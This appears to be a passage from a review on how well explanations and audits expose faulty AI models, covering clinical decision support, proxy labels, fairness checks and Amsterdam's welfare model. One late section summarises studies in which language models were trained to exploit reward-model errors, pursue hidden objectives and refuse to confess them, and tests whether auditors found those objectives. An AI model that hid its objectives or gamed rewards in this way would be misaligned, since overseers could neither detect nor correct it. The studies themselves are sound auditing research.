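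*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that explanations often increased clinicians' trust in very accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones. But clinicians often could not tell which individual recommendations were wrong, and explanations sometimes led them to accept more of the wrong ones.

Some favourable results come from tests that could not have detected over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain in accuracy, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct.

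Better-designed studies tend to find smaller benefits from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it reviewed, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The gain from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant.

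### Newer trials and language-model explanations

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. All 7,706 participants had AI help, and those who also saw explanations performed 0.09 standard deviations better. That would move an average participant from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. The gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. Haag measured overall accuracy, so explanations could have led people to follow both good and bad advice more often, with little effect on the average.

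Language models can write an argument for almost any answer, which might help people think or merely persuade them. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no meaningful gain in accuracy from such arguments. People relied on the AI more, and their reliance rose at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones. They also took longer to decide when the explanations were persuasive.

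iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports a similar outcome in an experiment with people who assess proposed innovations. AI recommendations alone improved the assessors' decisions. Adding a written explanation made the assessors follow the recommendations more often, even when they were incorrect, but did not improve the results. This is a trade-press account, so it is weaker evidence than the study itself.

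Matschak and colleagues studied why explanations have such inconsistent effects. In their experiment, 200 people sorted items into price classes with help from a fallible AI, and some of them saw which features had influenced the AI. People who found the system more transparent made fewer negative consultations, other things being equal. But they also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more negative consultations. The experimenters randomized the explanations but not the attitudes, so this causal account is less certain than a direct comparison of the groups would be.

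### Better explanations, trained users and feedback

Highlighted words and heat maps may be poor explanations. Bansal and colleagues tested better ones, for which one of the researchers chose the most telling phrases by hand. For beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw these explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. Haag also found no significant difference between lists of influential features, similar examples and counterfactuals.

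How easily a person can check an explanation may matter more. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI in some versions of the task, depending on how hard the maze and the explanation were and how much money was at stake. A heat map on an X-ray is hard to check because the reader still has to make the diagnosis. A warning that the model had ignored a patient's steroids would be easier to check, since the nurse could look at the drug chart.

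Users may also need practice. Medical training did not protect the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study from the model's errors, but it had not taught them how that model tended to fail. Berger, Burton and colleagues argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) that most experiments give people no chance to learn how a model fails. They reanalysed 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only ten had a condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

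Berger and colleagues compared each human-AI combination with the human or the AI alone, whichever did better. When people had explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they had both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.3, although the plausible range ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies had randomly assigned feedback, so something else about those experiments may have caused the difference.

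The comparison also does not isolate what explanations add. Bansal and colleagues gave participants feedback after every answer. Participants with explanations beat both the model and unaided people, but participants did just as well without explanations.

Feedback would be hard to provide in the hospital example. A nurse might find out weeks later that a patient had returned, and never find out that another had died at home. If the hospital based its feedback on readmission records, she would gradually come to trust the model for predicting readmission, which is the wrong outcome.

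The artificial setting is a more serious objection. Participants in online experiments have little at stake, and researchers choose the errors they see. Much of the evidence also depends on very few distinct mistakes: two unusual apartments in the pricing experiments, and eight wrong answers in each of Bansal and colleagues' sets of reviews. With thousands of participants, researchers can measure precisely how people respond to those errors, but they can't tell whether people would respond the same way to others.

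### Developers looking for faults

A developer can take days to study a model and test any suspicion before acting on it. She often wants to know whether the model relies on a *spurious cue*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the outcome. For example, an X-ray model might predict a disease from the tag printed on images from a hospital where that disease is common.

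In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on spurious cues by adding a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one category. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some of the participants about possible spurious cues.

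| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map of influential pixels | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for chosen concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

By median rating, no group rejected the faulty model without a warning. With a warning, only people who saw concept scores rejected it, and that method requires someone to name the suspected cue first. But explanations did slightly better than the paper's title suggests. Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two the same. A lower rating might at least lead a developer to investigate further.

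Heat maps also caused false alarms, because they tended to highlight the tag even when a model did not use it. A developer who already suspected the tag could wrongly conclude that the model relied on it. The methods worked especially poorly for the blurred background, which is harder to see as a distinct object.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some explanation methods may reveal unknown spurious cues. It compares explanations from models that rely on such a cue with explanations from models that do not. A difference shows that the explanations contain useful information. But a developer usually has no sound model to compare with the suspect one, and even with one would still have to recognize what the difference means.

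These findings are compatible with LIME's success on the messages about atheism, where the cue "Posting" was visible and plainly irrelevant. Explanations help less when a cue is hard to see or looks relevant. They can also create false confidence. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations led data scientists to place too much trust in models they were considering for use.

### People affected by a decision

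An applicant who is refused a loan has an advantage over both the nurse and the developer because she knows her own circumstances. Like Ms Alvarez, she may spot an outdated debt without understanding the model. Experiments in which people judge strangers' cases provide little evidence of how often this happens.

The closest evidence comes from *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, which tested members of the public on radiology reports. In some tasks, people's first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong, but people switched to the correct answer after seeing the explanation of the AI's mistake, apparently because it made them think again. Reading a report correctly is different from contesting a decision, where success also depends on having documents that prove the mistake and finding an official who will correct it.

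### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would show one group of nurses or doctors only a model's prediction, a second group the prediction with a real explanation, and a third the prediction with a convincing but false explanation. The third group would help test whether any benefit came from the explanation's content or only from making people stop and think. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports such a comparison on a small scale, in which the researchers shuffled the reasons for a recommended insulin dose in ten cases without telling the clinicians.

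Participants would record a judgement before seeing the model's prediction, again after seeing it, and a third time after seeing the explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses a similar staged design to separate the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation. But recording a first judgement may make people more careful, so some participants should see everything at once, as they would at work. The researchers would also give feedback to a random half of each group to test Berger and colleagues' claim directly.

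The study would mainly measure the share of the model's errors that people corrected and the share of its correct answers that they wrongly overruled. The errors should include isolated slips and a systematic fault, such as the one affecting patients on steroids, and participants should be able to report any pattern they notice. If real explanations helped people correct more errors than false ones did, without wrongly overruling more correct answers, that would be good evidence for using explanations to catch errors. If false explanations worked equally well, a simple reminder to think again might be just as effective.

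Such an experiment would have to be large. Like the trial of the radiotherapy model, it would need about 385 cases per group to detect a difference between 40% and 50%, and only judgements of wrong predictions would count as cases. If the model were wrong 10% of the time, each group would need about 3,850 judgements, and more in practice because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. Researchers could not ethically give wrong advice about patients still in treatment, so they would have to use old cases with known outcomes, perhaps as part of staff training.

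## Which checks reveal a wrong objective or proxy

A doctor who corrects a model's mistakes one patient at a time may never discover that it predicts the wrong thing. The care-management software had this fault, since it predicted patients' costs when hospitals wanted to know their health needs. Only some of the proposed remedies would have exposed it.

### Applying each remedy to the care-management software

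| Check | What it would probably have shown | When it could have exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping optimization early | Nothing, because the label was wrong from the start | If hospitals were already monitoring patients' health |
| Expert review of the inputs | A sensible list of diagnoses, drugs and past costs | If the experts also asked what the model predicted |
| A readable model | Reasonable weights for predicting cost | If a weight made no sense for illness |
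| A faithful explanation of one score | The inputs that raised or lowered that patient's predicted cost | If those inputs looked odd as signs of illness |
| An accuracy test against cost | Good predictions for Black and White patients | Never |
| A randomized trial | Whether patients did better with the software than without it | If the trial also tested a model with a different label |
| A plain statement of the target | That the model predicted cost | If the reader knew that equally ill people can cost different amounts |
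| A comparison with recorded illness | Sicker Black patients at the same score | If the illness records were sound |

Suppose the manufacturer had published a readable formula in which a past heart attack adds $9,000 to a patient's predicted cost and three missed appointments subtract $1,000. Both figures could be right about cost, since people who miss appointments receive less care. A doctor who thought the formula measured illness would object to the second figure, much as the Pittsburgh doctors questioned the asthma rule. But a formula that predicts cost instead of illness could also have the expected sign on every weight, and then she would find nothing to object to.

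The software could have performed well even in a randomized trial. Many patients with high predicted costs really were ill, so a hospital that used the software to fill its programme might have kept more people healthy than a hospital with no programme. But the trial would not have shown that software trained on a different label could have helped more people.

Stating the target plainly is much cheaper than running a trial, but people may still miss a problem when they read the statement. The manufacturer deliberately chose cost as the target, and a buyer who also assumed that sicker people cost more to treat would have accepted that choice. The statement is most useful when it prompts people to compare the scores with another outcome.

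That comparison can fail too, because medical records omit undiagnosed illnesses. If doctors had missed enough of Black patients' illnesses, the records would show no difference at a given score. Blood tests given to everyone in a small random sample would reveal the gap.

### Fraud and honest mistakes in British benefits

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wanted an algorithm to flag fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) reports that the department therefore used any inaccuracy in a claim as its proxy, so a claimant who misread a form counted the same as one who hid her savings. Independent investigations later found that the algorithm made more errors for some groups, including some defined by age and disability.

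Suppose, for example, that 500 claimants have simple circumstances and 500 have complicated ones, perhaps because of a disability. Each group includes ten fraudsters, but ten people in the first group and 40 in the second make honest mistakes. A model that correctly predicts inaccuracies will give the two groups risks of 4% and 10%, so investigators will concentrate on the second group even though fraud is equally common in both. A test of how well the model predicts inaccuracies would not reveal this problem, but a sample of claims for which investigators had established intent would.

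If the department mainly wanted to correct overpayments, whatever their cause, inaccuracy would be close to the right target. Coston's brief account relies on newspaper reports and does not show that the proxy caused the differences between groups.

### A test of discriminant validity

Amanda Coston, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a formal test for this kind of mistake. A score has *discriminant validity* if it does not capture things it is not meant to measure. For example, a depression questionnaire should not mainly identify people with anxiety.

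A developer lists one or more *permissible proxies*, which are reasonable stand-ins for the outcome of interest, and an *impermissible proxy*, which the model should not predict. The developer then recalibrates the score separately for each outcome by fitting an S-shaped curve that converts it into a probability. If gender is the impermissible proxy, this step measures how well the score can predict gender, even though the developers never intended that use.

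Next, the developer calculates each person's loss for each outcome, such as the log loss. If there is one permissible proxy, the developer uses a standard statistical test to check whether losses tend to be higher for the impermissible proxy. If there are several, the developer ranks the outcomes for each person from best to worst predicted and checks whether the impermissible proxy tends to rank near the bottom.

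The test has two possible verdicts, "discriminant" and "indiscriminant". "Discriminant" means there is good evidence that the score predicts the permissible proxies better. If it did not, the chance of this verdict would be at most 5% at the usual setting. "Indiscriminant" is inconclusive rather than a failure, because the sample may have been too small. Coston advises developers to collect more test data and, if the verdict stays the same, to reconsider what they are predicting. She warns against adjusting the model until it passes.

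Coston tried the test on a model that used law school applicants' admission test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, overall law school grades and passing the bar exam. Gender was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for only 2.4%, so the model passed. When race was the impermissible proxy, it was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students, and the result was indiscriminant. A second model, trained to conceal race, got the same result.

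The verdicts on race are weaker evidence than they seem, because 93% of the students in the data were White. After recalibration, a random score would give every student a 93% chance of being White, with a log loss of only 0.07 for each White student. For an outcome shared by half the students, such as above-median grades, the loss would be 0.69 for everyone. The random score would therefore also get an indiscriminant verdict, although it contains no information about race. Coston intends the recalibration to remove distortions caused by how common each outcome is, but it cannot remove this one.

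The AUC is better evidence against the first model, since it does not depend on how common an outcome is. It was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades, which the developers had trained the model to predict. The evidence against the second model is much weaker. Its score correlated at 0.10 with race and 0.16 with first-year grades, so the result against it may mostly reflect the small number of students who were not White.

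Coston also tested COMPAS, with re-arrest within two years as the permissible proxy. The verdict was indiscriminant for both being under 25 and being Black. The result for age has the same weakness as the one for race in the law school data, since only about a fifth of the defendants were under 25. But COMPAS predicted being under 25 almost as well as it predicted re-arrest, with AUCs of 0.69 and 0.70, which is still a reason to ask how much it adds to knowing a defendant's age. The result for race was very close, with a *p*-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Coston used that threshold because she was running two tests, and COMPAS would have passed if she had tested only race.

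Passing the test would not have made COMPAS a valid measure of crime, because re-arrest is itself a doubtful proxy. The test also depends on someone specifying the right variable to check. To detect the fault in the care-management software, the manufacturer would have had to list high cost as impermissible, but it considered cost a reasonable proxy for illness. Listing race instead might have missed the fault, because a score can underestimate how ill Black patients are without being much use for predicting which patients are Black.

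### Choosing among labels with AEquity

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes AEquity, a method for comparing labels before developers train the final model. AEquity uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each patient's record and then tries to rebuild it. The researchers train this network on larger and larger samples and measure how fast its errors fall. From that curve, they estimate how many records the network needs to learn what a group of patients looks like.

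A test of AEquity used 1,024 patients from the care-management data, about 3% of the total. For each label, it compared the Black and White patients whom that label placed at high risk. With total cost as the label, the network needed almost 40% more records for one race than for the other, which suggests that the label was selecting different kinds of patients. With active chronic conditions as the label, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. AEquity therefore favoured active chronic conditions, the label that Obermeyer and colleagues had found less biased. The usual performance measures had not singled it out.

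Among low-risk patients, some difference between the races remained whichever label was used. The method also measures how hard a group is for a model to learn, not how ill its members are, so two groups could get the same result even if one was much sicker.

The label with the smallest difference between groups may also be the wrong one for the decision. In a national health survey, the difference between Black and White people was smaller for death within five years than for death within one year, so the five-year label was preferable under AEquity. But a hospital deciding whom to call this week would need to know who is in immediate danger. AEquity can compare only labels that somebody has already recorded, and Gulamali and colleagues note that creating better ones takes time, money and expertise.

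### Why subgroup comparisons can mislead

The usual check for unfairness is to compare a model's performance across groups, but similar results did not prove the care-management software fair. A difference in performance does not prove unfairness either. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model usually performs differently across groups whose circumstances differ.

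Suppose half of a hospital's younger patients have a 10% risk of falling ill and the other half have a 90% risk, while every older patient has a 50% risk. A model that estimates all these risks perfectly will have an AUC of 0.90 for younger patients and 0.50 for older ones. The AUC is lower for older patients because nothing in the hospital's data distinguishes those who will fall ill from those who won't, not because the model is faulty.

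Pfohl and colleagues suggest supplementing the usual comparison with one that adjusts for such differences. An auditor can give more weight to some patients so that the whole population resembles the group in question, and then compare the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on the group. But deciding what to adjust for requires assumptions about what causes the groups to differ.

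Adjusting for patients' recorded characteristics will explain the difference in an ideal model's performance between groups if patients with the same characteristics have the same risk in every group. The adjustment generally won't explain the difference if one group also has an unrecorded cause of illness. It can also hide a fault, because a badly trained model may perform equally badly for similar patients in every group. If the records systematically leave out certain patients, neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted comparison is reliable unless the auditor knows how those patients were left out.

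### Auditing small sets of similar patients

*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking whether a model's predictions are too high or too low within *pockets*, which are sets of similar patients. To form the pockets, Modenesi and colleagues train a large collection of decision trees to predict the outcome. Two patients count as similar if many of the trees sort them into the same final branch. Modenesi and colleagues then use separate data to check the predictions in each pocket. They don't need access to the model itself, so the method also works on secret models.

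They applied this to 48,784 synthetic records based on the care-management data, first converting the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was almost exactly right, at 1.35 conditions compared with an actual 1.36, because errors in different groups cancelled out. Predictions were 0.78 too low in a group of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the records, and 0.19 to 0.72 too high in the four healthier groups. For the 3% of records with the most earlier conditions and kidney disease, the score predicted 4.3 conditions when patients had 7.7.

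The score also underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients', for two reasons. Black patients were more likely to be in the high blood pressure pocket (49%, compared with 33% of White patients), where the score was too low for both races. Within that pocket, the score also underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'. Raising every prediction in the pocket would reduce the part of the gap caused by more Black patients being in it, but not the gap between Black and White patients within it.

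To isolate the effect of the label, Modenesi and colleagues trained two more models that were identical except that one learned to predict cost and the other chronic conditions. The cost model made errors in the same places as the commercial score. The conditions model had no detectable error in any pocket, and the overall gap between Black and White patients fell from about 0.60 conditions to 0.13. The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which an auditor who checked only race would have missed.

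These figures describe synthetic records, not the original patients. The method can also miss errors linked to a feature unrelated to the outcome. More importantly, as Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge, their audit exposed the problem with the cost label only because the data also included a count of chronic conditions.

When the outcome is sound, the same method can find other faults. APACHE IVa, a score that estimates intensive-care patients' risk of dying in hospital, predicted a death rate of 11.0% when the actual rate was 8.1%. In a low-risk group that made up half the stays, it predicted more than twice as many deaths as occurred. In a moderate-risk group, the researchers detected no error, so lowering every prediction by the same amount could have made the score less accurate there.

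### Searching a language model for a hidden objective

Auditors of a language model may have no list of candidate outcomes, because training can give the model an objective that nobody wrote down. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested whether people could find such an objective. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models. It learned about these errors from invented documents, which claimed, for example, that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate.

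Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done. Three had access to its internal numbers and training data, and all three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke unusual behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find it.

Only one team was in that position, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much access matters. The training data also included documents describing the errors the model had learned to exploit. Auditors looking for an objective that arose by accident might find no such documents.

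Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI system based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model many times with different tools, making ten guesses each time. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

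With only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which raised this to 58%, used another language model to write many varied openings and had the suspect model continue them as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. Tools that examined or changed the model's internal activations were less useful overall. They helped somewhat with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One of these tools, meant to make the model more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

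These results are consistent with the earlier experiment, because none of the AI investigator's tools let it search the training data. They also show that finding evidence is not enough. Some tools produced useful clues that the investigator ignored, could not separate from noise, or failed to turn into the right guess. A more capable investigator, or a person, might have used those clues better.

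The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of investigations when developers had planted the behaviour by training the model on documents. It helped much less when they had used example conversations, and its benefit largely disappeared after stronger training against confessing. Finding nothing in such an audit is therefore only weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective, especially if training has taught the model not to reveal one.

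### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam followed much of the advice that critics give to governments. Its Smart Check model was meant to help officials decide which welfare applications to investigate. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch national Algorithm Register, the model used 15 data points, including income, assets and housing, and showed officials which data had led to each recommendation. An official then checked whether an investigation was justified, a second investigated, and a third made the final decision. The city also assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights.

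When early tests revealed bias, the city revised the model. It then reported that the new version treated people more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate. The city tried it on real applications from April to July 2023. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's description of a reporting project on the system, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the model. The city found that it was still neither fair nor effective, according to a feature republished by the Pulitzer Center.

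The city was also unusually open. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city immediately supplied all the code and related documents a reporter asked for. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

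Disclosure, explanations and bias correction did not make Amsterdam's Smart Check good enough to use. But the pilot revealed problems that remained after the earlier tests, and the city acted on them. It may have avoided harm that a city without such checks would not have noticed.

The choice of target may have contributed to the difficulty. According to the register, the city trained Smart Check on past records to recognize applications that "required further investigation", but the register doesn't explain how anyone decided which applications did. If the labels came from officials' past decisions, the model would have learned what officials found suspicious, including their mistakes. To find out whether the model was better than those officials, the city would need another outcome to judge both by, such as the results of investigating a random sample of applications.

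The register entry also shows how disclosure can leave out the most useful result, because it does not report what the pilot found. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, two years after the project ended. The entry marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists the advantages the city expected.
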